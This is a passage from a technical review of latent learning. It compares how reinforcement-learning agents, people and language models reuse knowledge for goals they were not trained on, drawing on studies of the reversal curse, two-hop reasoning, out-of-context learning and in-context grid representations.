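The seven-state maze shows why this helps. Suppose the agent has always looked for C, going from S to R and then into C, and has never entered D. While replaying its visit to R, it imagines entering D with D as its goal. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of that step for goal D rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent then replays its real step from S to R, again with goal D, raising that step's value to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If it is later asked to find D, it will turn right on its first run.

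In longer mazes, the real steps the agent chose to reach g may lead away from g′. Multitask Preplay can pass a reward back over many steps at once, but it stops at any step where the agent would have acted differently for g′. It also lowers the values of actions missing from the stored experience. Otherwise the agent might overestimate an action's value for g′ and never discover the mistake, because it does not take that action while pursuing g.

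### People in the same mazes

Carvalho and colleagues tested whether people do something similar. In each maze experiment, 100 participants steered a triangle to collect objects. They practised fetching some objects, then had one attempt at fetching another. If they had already worked out how to reach it from a familiar route, they should tend to take that route even when another was shorter.

People reused the old route on 62% of attempts in the first experiment, and made their first move faster when they did. In the second experiment, a shortcut reduced the best route from 61 steps to 55, but people still reused the old route 63% of the time. The researchers ran several algorithms on the same test.

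| | Reached the object in the shortcut test | Reused the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask Preplay | 98% | 99.5% |
| Depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before trying another | About as often as people | 39% |
| Breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route | About as often as people | 0% |
| Successor features, a version of the successor representation based on landmarks | 8% | – |
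| Hindsight experience replay, which treats places the agent reached as if they had been its goals | 6% | – |

The last two methods failed because they learned only from the agent's real steps, and the test object was not on any of its practised routes. With successor features, the agent could detect that it was near the object but could not work out how to leave the route and reach it.

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people most resemble Multitask Preplay. The response times support this, since the two search methods do not predict faster first moves on reused routes. But people's reuse rate of 63% is closer to that of depth-first search (24 percentage points away) than to that of Multitask Preplay (about 37 points away). People may sometimes use a prepared route and sometimes plan a new one, which would fit both results better than either algorithm alone.

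Two further experiments compared how quickly people made their first move from familiar and unfamiliar places. They were slightly faster from a point on a practised route 56 steps from the object than from an unfamiliar place 44 steps away. They were also faster from a point where they would have to leave a practised route than from an unfamiliar place at the same distance. They may have already worked out the way, or they may have needed less time to recognize where they were. A useful control would place a new object beside the familiar route only at the test. People could not have prepared for it, so any remaining advantage would come from knowing the place.

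In most of these experiments, people knew during training which object the test would ask for and were promised a bonus for reaching it quickly, so they could prepare for a known goal, which is not latent learning. In one version without this information, people still moved faster from the familiar place. In a larger world based on the game Craftax, they reused old routes about 67% of the time whether or not they knew the test object in advance.

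Even these versions resemble MERLIN's level more than the gridworld. Participants completed four rounds, each with training followed by a test, so from the second round on they had good reason to expect a question about an object they had not practised fetching. Results from the first round alone would be better evidence of latent learning.

### Choosing what to practise

In a separate experiment, Carvalho and colleagues trained agents on the full game of Craftax and tested them in 10,000 new worlds. Multitask Preplay did better than Dyna, which trained for the same number of steps but imagined pursuing only the main goal. It also did better than agents without imagination that trained for ten times as many steps. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the tendency of certain objects to appear together. Because the test worlds were new, the agent's knowledge had to be general,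 as in Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiments.

Both Dyna and Multitask Preplay used a perfect simulator as their model of the environment. An agent that imagines walking to an object in such a simulator can discover a route it never saw. The results are therefore good evidence that practising other goals is a useful way to use a world model, but they don't show that the agent can learn the model. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would generally have to learn it from experience.

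The agent also needs to know in advance which goals to practise. The researchers gave it a list and had it choose uniformly among the accessible goals. In Craftax, a language model used the game's rules to write a function that marked which achievements were currently possible. For every replayed step, the agent imagined ten runs of up to 20 steps each, or up to 200 steps in total. With many more possible goals, the same computation would give each one less practice.

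The agent gets this practice only for goals on its list. In the gridworld, it could rehearse finding the five held-out objects if the list included them. Otherwise, finding them would still depend on what the agent happened to learn from its other training. Carvalho and colleagues suggest choosing goals by how uncertain the agent is about them or how likely they are to matter. This could save computation, but the agent would still have to guess which goals it will need.

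With retrieval, an agent does not have to guess its future goals, because it can wait until it knows its goal and then look for a useful episode. Finding that episode is difficult, and the gridworld agents relied on an oracle to do it. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each other. An agent could practise the goals it is most likely to face and store its episodes for goals it did not expect.

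## Facts that pretrained language models can state but not reuse

The models in the codebook and reversal experiments were trained only on artificial text. A pretrained model has already been trained on a large amount of ordinary writing, in which people often state a relation in both directions, so it might have learned to store facts in a form that works either way. To test this, researchers fine-tune pretrained models on invented facts, which the models can't have seen during pretraining, and then ask questions that require using those facts in a new way.

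### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the best-known failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on single sentences about made-up celebrities. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first. Sentences about a third group used both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings.

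| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name. Accuracy could also miss a weak trace of the fact, so the researchers compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set and found no difference. Smaller models, a model from Meta's Llama family and a much larger set of facts gave the same result. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can reverse a statement that is in its prompt.

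Word order mattered just as much when the sentences were instructions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on rules for answering particular questions, along with worked examples for most of the rules. On questions for which they had seen no example, the models answered more than 80% when the rule gave the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

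The celebrity-parents test used real people and no fine-tuning. GPT-4 named the parents of 1,000 celebrities correctly 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the child of each parent, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in all of these pairs, so the gap between the two directions is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%.

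This second test is weaker evidence than the first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private people. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, which makes the privacy explanation less likely. But the test still can't show which sentences the models were trained on, or in which order.

Other researchers soon found that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and the models did far better on reversals. They argue that training on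 more text would not be enough, because most names are rare and many facts appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents, and put the same documents in the prompt of another copy that had not been trained on them. Both copies then answered multiple-choice questions.

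| Material | Fine-tuned on the documents | Documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | Worse than with the prompt | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon) | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Short articles about 110 linked categories, with nonsense words | Above chance even on reversals | Moderately better on most questions |

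Each celebrity question in the first row had four options, so a model that had learned nothing useful would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always preferred names that had been answers in training. As with the codebooks, training had left it with a habit that worked against the correct answer. A fairer test would take the wrong options from names that had never been answers either. The nonsense comparisons avoid this problem because the model chooses only between "more" and "less", and the prompt still had an advantage there.

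The advantage of the prompt also has limits. With the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents because longer prompts confused the model. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the prompted model much worse. On some questions, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in the prompt than after fine-tuning. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was its parent category, even the larger model gained very little from having them in the prompt.

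Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to rewrite each sentence and spell out what follows from it, including its reversal. They also gave the model the whole dataset and asked it to draw conclusions linking each document to the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences raised the score on the celebrity reversals close to the score from prompting, and it often beat prompting on the linked categories.

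This is a useful training method, but the improved scores don't show latent learning, because the training text now contains the reversed facts, which were inferred earlier in a prompt. Like Multitask Preplay, in which an agent practises other goals before anyone sets them, the method does the work in advance and prepares the model only for questions that a person or a model thought to work out.

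### Two facts learned apart

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts, whereas a reversal needs only one. For example, in their invented world, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question, answered both directly and step by step, which gave the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the two separate facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data.

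All four models recalled the separate facts. They did well on the 243 combined questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was no more likely than a random city from the other answers.

The order in which a transformer's layers store facts is a poor explanation for scores at chance. A transformer passes a question through its layers in a fixed sequence, so it must look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than the one that holds her birthplace. If training scatters facts evenly over the layers, about half of the chains should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still failed. Training the model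 to represent "Hay" partway through the computation didn't help either. It learned to do so for the questions in training but not for new ones.

The model did succeed when both facts about a chain appeared in the same training document. This may not be inference, since reading "Russ" and "Showing" together can link them directly. Accuracy fell back to chance when facts about ten other chains separated the two.

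In another version of the experiment, only the first fact is invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on what the model already knew about Scala. When asked directly for a property of that person's favourite language, such as its creator, the model was right about 20% of the time across 17 sets of facts. It knew only about 65% of the real-world facts it needed, so even combining the facts perfectly would have given a score of about 65%. Balesni and colleagues consider the result definite proof that models can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps.

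The researchers suggest that the failures arise because training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, while in the second step it must start a lookup from "Hay". The model's internal codes for the name in these two roles may not match. Scala appears often in both roles in pretraining text, which might explain why it works better as a link, though they leave this open.

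The results in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) fit this idea. On a 1,380-question version of the same benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning scored 17%, and adding either of Balesni and colleagues' extra training signals gave 16 to 22%. Only a method that stores new facts in the form in which the model reads familiar ones did better. The models' knowledge of the real entities limited the possible score to about 66%.

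The failure extends beyond marriages and birthplaces. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RANK, a testbed that generates networks of invented facts and asks questions that need one or more steps through them. Models fine-tuned on the simple facts failed completely at questions that needed more steps. With more varied training data, models suddenly switched from memorizing to generalizing. Models given the facts in the prompt did worse as the number of steps and the number of facts increased.

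*ImplicitHop* (2026) includes the component checks that such tests need. It takes chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. For questions that rely on a model's memory, it uses a chain only if the model answers each link correctly when asked about it separately. Models also did poorly when the prompt supplied the facts. With reasoning switched off, 15 models failed at long-range questions about a network of 50 to 60 points that the prompt described in full.

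### Separate stores for one fact

A model that stores a fact and its reverse separately may also store the English and Swahili versions of a fact separately. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) uses "compartmentalization" to mean a model's failure to treat different presentations of one thing as the same. Howe and Wingate created an extreme case by copying a model's vocabulary to make up to eight codes, which shared no tokens but presented the same kind of text. In one comparison, a model with 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to predict text equally well with eight codes as with one.

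The network could avoid this penalty. It disappeared when the researchers started each word with the same internal vector in every code, but ordinary training from a random start did not find that solution. They then added passages that gave the same text in two codes. The models quickly learned to translate, but in most conditions this did not merge what they had learned in each code. When a model with about a billion weights was trained on eight codes, the paired passages helped only once they made up half of the training data. Like the models that could reverse a fact in their input but not in memory, these models could convert one form into the other but did not apply this skill to what they had stored.

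In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions with answers, or as both. A model trained only on biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in that format. Adding the questions reduced this to 18.8%, although they contained the same facts. With separate vocabularies for the two formats, the figure was 51.5%, so the formats interfered more when they shared words. Accuracy on the questions stayed near 100% throughout. The task was deliberately too large for a model of that size to memorize easily, so these figures measure competition for limited capacity and are weak evidence about a large model with capacity to spare.

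*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measures more directly how much a model learns about a fact in one language from reading it in another. The researchers trained a model with 360 million weights on English and Arabic text and inserted invented facts at controlled rates. Reading a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the test. If the effects of these readings add up, about 110 readings in the other language would match one in the test language. At 7 billion weights the value was 5.9%, or about 17 readings, so scale helped but most of the gap remained.

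Neither experiment involved a frontier model. However, Howe and Wingate cite work by Nitay Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models can complete many facts in a Wikipedia-like passage but can't give the same facts when asked a question. A recall check should therefore test the fact in more than one format, or it may overstate what the model can draw on.

### Facts that models do act on

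Other experiments test whether a model can behave according to a description it has only read. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, each with its own task. According to one document, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. At test time, the model is asked how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, and it passes if it replies in German. It has seen no examples of Pangolin's replies and is not allowed to reason aloud before answering.

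GPT-3 scored about 0% after fine-tuning on repeated copies of the descriptions. It began to succeed when the researchers reworded each description in 300 ways, and larger models did better. The score exceeded an untrained model's 2% even when only a tenth of the training documents were rewordings. In a harder version, the prompt names only the company that makes Pangolin, and the model has to connect the company with the chatbot through a separate document. Models partly succeeded at this, contrary to what Balesni and colleagues' results would suggest.

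In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on examples and descriptions that conflicted. The examples were conversations in which an assistant always declined to give advice about body parts but readily gave advice about objects. The descriptions were documents stating that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that the conversations never mentioned, although the examples suggest refusing such questions.

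The descriptions had a small effect, multiplying the odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by about 1.8 in the direction they called for (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.6). Meinke and Evans liken this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises 1% only to about 1.8%. The effect also grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion weights. This is another form of the competing-drive design, since the model had a strong practised response and the descriptions it had also read barely shifted that response.

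Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, had much clearer success. Their facts are short computer programs. A model might read the code of a function called Zibble that doubles a number and then subtracts 3, and later have to say what Zibble gives for 7. Training had two stages:

1. The model read the code of 100 functions and practised running them on examples.
2. It read the code of 100 other functions, with no examples of running them.

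After both stages, Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, ran the second set of functions correctly 37% of the time. It scored zero before training and little or nothing after either stage alone. In one comparison, training on a function's code helped as much as training on up to 100 examples. Models trained similarly on grammar rules could also write sentences that obeyed grammars they had only seen described. However, models followed instructions from their training data less reliably than instructions in the prompt.

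Cook and colleagues also reversed the stages, training the model on all the code first and then having it practise on half of the functions. This worked too, and reinforcement learning did better than copying worked examples. This order is closer to the rat experiments, because the model reads the code before it has practised using any of it, and later training makes the knowledge usable. On familiar kinds of programming problems, however, this version did only about as well as practice alone.

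Cook and colleagues, like Berglund's group, got good results only when they varied the text around each description, and varied wording also produced the sudden improvement on RANK. However, 30 wordings of a celebrity fact did not help models state it in reverse. Rewording a fact in the same order seems to make a model less dependent on one particular sentence without enabling it to recall the fact in the opposite order.

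The successes and failures also differ in whether the test prompt contains what came first or second in training. The prompt in the function experiment contains the function's name, which came before the code in training, just as "Pangolin" came before "answers in German". In the reversal tests, the prompt contains what came second. The Llama models showed the same contrast within one experiment, where they followed rules written with the question first and ignored rules written with the answer first.

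### Whether association explains the successes

The reversal curse is a failure, so it offers no success that a skeptic could explain by saying that models only follow associations between words and don't apply facts. If anything, it shows that these associations run in one direction, because a symmetrical link between a name and a description would have made the reverse question easy.

The reply is strongest for the linked categories, where other facts can point to the answer. Lampinen and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, and they suspect that some syllogisms also follow familiar patterns of words. It could plausibly explain the chatbot results too, since a model that links "Pangolin" with German might start writing German without representing anything about a chatbot. In one example from Berglund and colleagues, the model answers in German as Pangolin but fails to give a country's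 calling code as another chatbot. One example is weak evidence, but scores for each task would show whether easy associations account for most of the success. Even if they do, the model must have learned those associations from the descriptions, since it had no other source.

Meinke and Evans balanced their descriptions so that some called for advice and others for refusal. Mentioning an ear therefore can't account for the effect, and they report that further controls rule out keyword matching. Association is an even less likely explanation for the functions, because no word in Zibble's code is associated with 11 and the model has to compute it.

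| Experiment | Could association explain the success? | Is it a latent learning test? |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up celebrities, reversed | No success | Yes |
| Celebrity parents | Possibly | Resembles one, but the training text is unknown |
| Linked categories, after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with clues that make success hard to interpret |
| Fine-tuning with added inferences | Not needed | No, the training text gives the answers |
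| Two invented facts, learned apart | No success | Yes |
| Two invented facts in one document | Yes | Borderline |
| One invented and one real fact | Very unlikely | Yes |
| RANK, after training on simple facts | No success | Yes |
| Biographies and questions | Not relevant | No, the model practises both formats |
| Facts across languages | Little success | Yes, or close to it |
| Fictional chatbots | Partly | Yes |
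| Advice about body parts | Unlikely | Yes, against a practised habit |
| Functions seen only as code | No | Yes, after practice on other functions |

The last row raises the same question as MERLIN, which had learned from other episodes to look up objects it had passed. Cook and colleagues' models had practised turning code into behaviour, but never with the functions in the test, so the task still counts as latent. However, the result shows what a model can do after training that teaches it to use what it reads. Models without that practice scored low, so reading alone was not enough.

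### Letting the model write out what it remembers

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. A model that can reason step by step (chain of thought) could first recite a fact and then use it from its own output.

On two-step questions, all four of Balesni and colleagues' models went from chance to high accuracy when they wrote out the steps. Once a model has written "Hay", the answer to the first lookup, it can use it to start the second. Balesni and colleagues attribute the failure without written steps to the lack of this link. The models had practised writing out steps on other chains, though, and Llama did much worse when the researchers removed the worked steps from its training. On real-world questions, models up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better with steps than without, even when they knew the separate facts. The gap may shrink in larger models, but they could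 have answered some questions correctly without steps because they had read the combined answer somewhere.

Writing out steps also helped Qwen3 and GPT-4o run functions they had seen only as code. Some models could run a function without writing out steps, but less accurately. When the task combined two functions the models had learned separately, only GPT-4o had any success answering directly.

Reversals are harder to fix in this way, as Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen found with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because the model has to begin with Daphne Barrington's name to recite "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the question asks for that name. Checking one candidate after another may work for 30 celebrities but would take far too long for everyone the model has read about.

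Fine-tuning a reasoning model on different numbers of made-up celebrities would be a good way to measure this. If the model succeeds by proposing names, its accuracy should fall or its reasoning should grow longer as the number of celebrities increases, whereas the number should hardly matter if the model can recall the sentence from the description.

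## Maps that language models form from a prompt but do not use

A model that can't reuse a fact from its weights may be failing to find it. Putting the fact in the prompt avoids this difficulty, because the model can look back at the whole prompt while answering, and the models discussed so far usually did well when the facts were there. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. Their prompts contained enough information to work out the layout of a small grid, and the models' internal activity came to resemble that grid, but the models mostly could not answer simple questions that depended on the layout.

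### A walk over hidden places

The experiment builds on work by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), who gave language models random walks through hidden layouts. A layout could be, for example, a 3-by-3 grid of nine unrelated words.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | apple | sand | math |
| Middle | river | chair | lamp |
| Bottom | coin | bird | glove |

The model never sees this table. It reads only the words that a walker passes while moving from square to neighbouring square, such as:

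*apple sand chair river coin bird chair lamp math sand apple river chair bird glove lamp*

The model can learn from "apple river" that these two words are neighbours, but it is not told that river is below apple or that there is a grid. It has to infer from the pattern of neighbours that apple, river and coin lie in a straight line. The 15 steps of this walk cross all 12 links in the grid, so a reader could reconstruct the grid by hand, though perhaps rotated or flipped.

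Park and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Their layouts included a 4-by-4 grid, a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30 words. For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over the word's recent appearances, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough steps in the prompt, the plot looked like the hidden layout.

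They also measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar internal activity. It reached its minimum shortly before the model began to improve rapidly at predicting a valid next word.

A model could predict valid words without a map by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating whatever followed it. Park and colleagues calculated how quickly a model that copies this way would improve. With n places, the chance that the current word has already appeared among l random words is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which for a ring of 50 words is 64% after 50 words. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then steeply, which does not fit this curve or a similar one for a model that must see a word twice before copying.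 In a preliminary test, they also altered the network's activity along the plotted directions, and this affected its predictions. This is better evidence that the map helps the model continue the walk.

### A question that needs the layout

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model could use the map for anything else. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) and OLMo 2 13B, all models whose internals researchers can inspect. The words were arranged in grids or lines of 16 or 25. The maps generally formed as before, though in some cases they appeared early in the walk and then deteriorated.

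The first test still required a valid next word, but varied where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Models did well in the first condition and poorly in the second, even though their internal maps were about equally good in both. Even walks of 1,500 words did not improve performance in the second condition.

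This result may reflect copying more than the use of maps. When a model continues the walk, the current word comes immediately before the one it must supply, so it can repeat what followed that word earlier. After an interruption, it must first find the last word of the walk. A model that relied on copying would therefore do worse after an interruption whether or not it had a map.

The second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, is harder to pass by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of an unstated rule. In the 3-by-3 grid, it might pair apple with coin and sand with bird, and the model must then give math's partner. The rule is to move two squares down, so the answer is glove. Math and glove never appear side by side in the walk, and the model needs the position of each to find the answer.

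The researchers used one-step and two-step rules, and on the larger grid a rule of two squares down and one across. They usually gave 10 examples and tested each combination with 1,000 different assignments of words. The Gemma and OLMo models did poorly throughout. Their best grid results were about 40%, for both the one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid.

Even 40% accuracy is weak evidence that the models used the layout. Under the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the word in question, so a model that picks any neighbour from the walk would score 33% on that grid. The two-step rule allows guessing by elimination. The grid contains only eight pairs that fit this rule, so Lepori and colleagues could give only six examples. Those examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so a model that picked one of the remaining three at random would also be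 right a third of the time.

Several checks narrow down the reason for the failure.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't work out the rule | State each word's coordinates in the prompt | Usually much better, with some models above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid |
| The walk is too short | Lengthen it to 1,500 words | No improvement for Gemma 27B |
| The model does not connect the examples with the walk | First show three walks over the same grid, each followed by examples | Still poor |
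| The prompt has the wrong format | Put everything in the user's message | About as poor for Gemma 27B |

Lepori and colleagues also found that the grid was less clear in the model's internal activity for words in the examples than in its activity for the same words in the walk. The model seems to form a map while reading the walk but not to fully carry it over when the words reappear in a new task.

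### Reasoning models and grids

A model that can write out its reasoning could also solve the problem by listing each word's neighbours, identifying the four corners (which have only two neighbours each) and rebuilding the grid from there. A walk of 1,500 words on a 4-by-4 grid provides ample information for this, since it crosses each of the 24 links about 60 times on average.

Lepori and colleagues gave walks of this length to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Most of these models could give a valid next word after an interruption, and some did fairly well at adaptive world modelling on lines. Their accuracy collapsed on grids, but both Gemini models solved the same grid problems almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates.

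To test whether the Gemini models had recognized the grid, the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind the walk. An automatic grader accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models did well but not perfectly. Telling models the size of the grid, and that the examples paired one position with another, raised their scores on the original task, but they still made errors. Part of the difficulty is therefore placing the words, even when a model has been told about the grid.

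Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. The researchers speculate that in those cases Flash relied on its internal map instead of a faulty written reconstruction. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on grids.

### Having a map without using it

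Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a task if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if it does not. Finding a grid in a network's activity does not show that the network uses it, because the representation could be inert.

*ICLR* contains a small example of a model whose most visible internal structure did not determine its answers. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions of activity still showed the normal week. The new order appeared only in weaker directions, but the model's predictions followed it when the prompt was long enough.

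A map might also form as a by-product. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) argues that these layouts arise because language models have a built-in bias towards low-frequency representations, which change little from one neighbour to the next. If a network tends to make its activity for neighbouring words more alike, a grid can emerge even if later layers don't use it. This would explain why a model with a clear map can still answer incorrectly, though Park and colleagues' intervention suggests that the map helps somewhat in predicting the next word.

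As in Tolman's experiment, the learner passes through a series of places before it has a task that needs their layout. The model does have a goal of sorts during the walk, because it was trained to predict each next word, and knowing which words are neighbours helps with that. But predicting neighbours gives it no practice at finding the word two squares down.

Unlike a rat, which has to remember the maze, the model still has the whole walk in its input when it is asked the question. Neither forgetting nor a failure to retrieve information from its weights can therefore explain why it fails. The small models that reversed facts in their prompts had an easier task, because one sentence contained the whole fact. In this task, the layout is spread over hundreds of steps.

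### CogEval and a reward that moves

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), described environments to the models in words. It adapted experiments, several led by Momennejad, in which people had learned the layouts of such environments from pictures or videos. CogEval is a general procedure for testing abilities such as planning, which repeats trials and systematically varies the task. The tests varied the layout (six graphs), the subject (such as rooms or social ties) and the kind of question.

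One prompt describes almost the same maze as the seven-state example used earlier. A lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. In the version where the reward changes, the visitor starts in room 3, enters room 5 and finds $100. The chest in room 6 still holds $50. When asked which room to choose from the lobby, the model should now answer room 1, although nobody in the story has walked from the lobby to the $100.

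The table gives mean scores between 0 and 1 for three of the models, averaged over different layouts.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Reach a place three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Choose a path after the reward changes | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Choose a path after the connections change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

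A score of 0.67 is hard to interpret, because a guess between two rooms is right half the time. The mistakes on larger layouts are more informative. In graphs made of dense clusters, models could list which rooms were connected but invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went in circles. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 attempts at the setting with the least random output and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Size alone does not explain the errors, since models did worse on a tree with 7 places than on parallel lines with 12.

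Momennejad and colleagues suggest that models succeeded on small layouts because the prompt described entire routes, so after a change the models only had to adjust one step of a route they had already read. For the larger graphs, the prompt listed single connections, and the models had to join them into a path.

CogEval is only partly a latent learning test, because in many of its tasks the rooms contain rewards from the start, so the model already has a goal when it reads about the layout. Moving the reward is still a useful test, because the model must then use the old layout to reach a new goal. The researchers had no human scores on the same prompts, so it is unclear how hard the questions are for people.

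GPT-4's scores do not show how well current models would do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still counts CogEval as evidence against world models, but notes that CogEval tested the frontier models of its time. Gemini 2.5's near-perfect scores with stated coordinates suggest that models have become better at using a layout given in the prompt, though applying a rule on a grid is easier than planning a route through clusters. Models still went in circles in *MazeEval* (2025), where every failed run ended because the model had visited the same square at least ten times, even though it had a complete record of its path. The models rarely hit walls, so they understood the immediate feedback about where they could move.

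### Links that models do combine

There is better evidence that models use relations they have just read. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 open models with 600 million to about 70 billion weights. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The model then had to answer a question about an implied relation, such as the one between Alice and Carol. Models with more than about 10 billion weights could usually do this in most of the 14 settings, which included family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. They also succeeded when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

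Qin and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity to see which parts it used. They recorded the activity for the prompt about Alice and for another one, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". In the first recording, they replaced the activity at the first mention of Beth with the activity at the first mention of Eve, and then asked questions. The model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, with Alice, not Daisy, as her mother and Carol as her daughter. The model therefore keeps the structure of the family separate from the names in it.

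Another experiment tested whether models compute indirect relations while reading the prompt or only when asked about them. A second prompt began "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. The researchers copied the model's internal activity for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt into the original one. If that activity already encoded Carol's relation to Alice, the model's answers should have changed from granddaughter to sister, but they mostly did not. Models therefore seem to store each stated link and combine the links when a question requires it, although in some cases, especially in family trees, the answers shifted towards the second prompt.

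The researchers could also make the model give a false answer about a relationship in one direction only. After one edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. This is strong causal evidence that the model used the information they had changed.

The model passes a small latent learning test in Qin and colleagues' study, because their prompts give the relations before the question. This result is compatible with those of Lepori and colleagues, because the tasks differ in two ways. Qin and colleagues' prompts involve three people and two links, which are much easier to handle than the 16 or 25 places in Lepori and colleagues' task. Each link also has a label, such as "has daughter", that the model can combine with the label of the next link, whereas the walk shows only that two words are neighbours. To find the word two squares down, a model that works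 by combining links would first have to work out which links point down.

Labelling the steps of the walk, as in "apple, down, river", would test this explanation. If models could then find the word two squares down, the difficulty would be inferring directions, and if they still failed, it would be keeping track of so many links. Researchers could also use the editing method to test directly whether the model uses the map, by swapping the grid positions of two words in its internal activity after the walk and checking whether its answers change to match.

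## Language models trained without reward before training with reward

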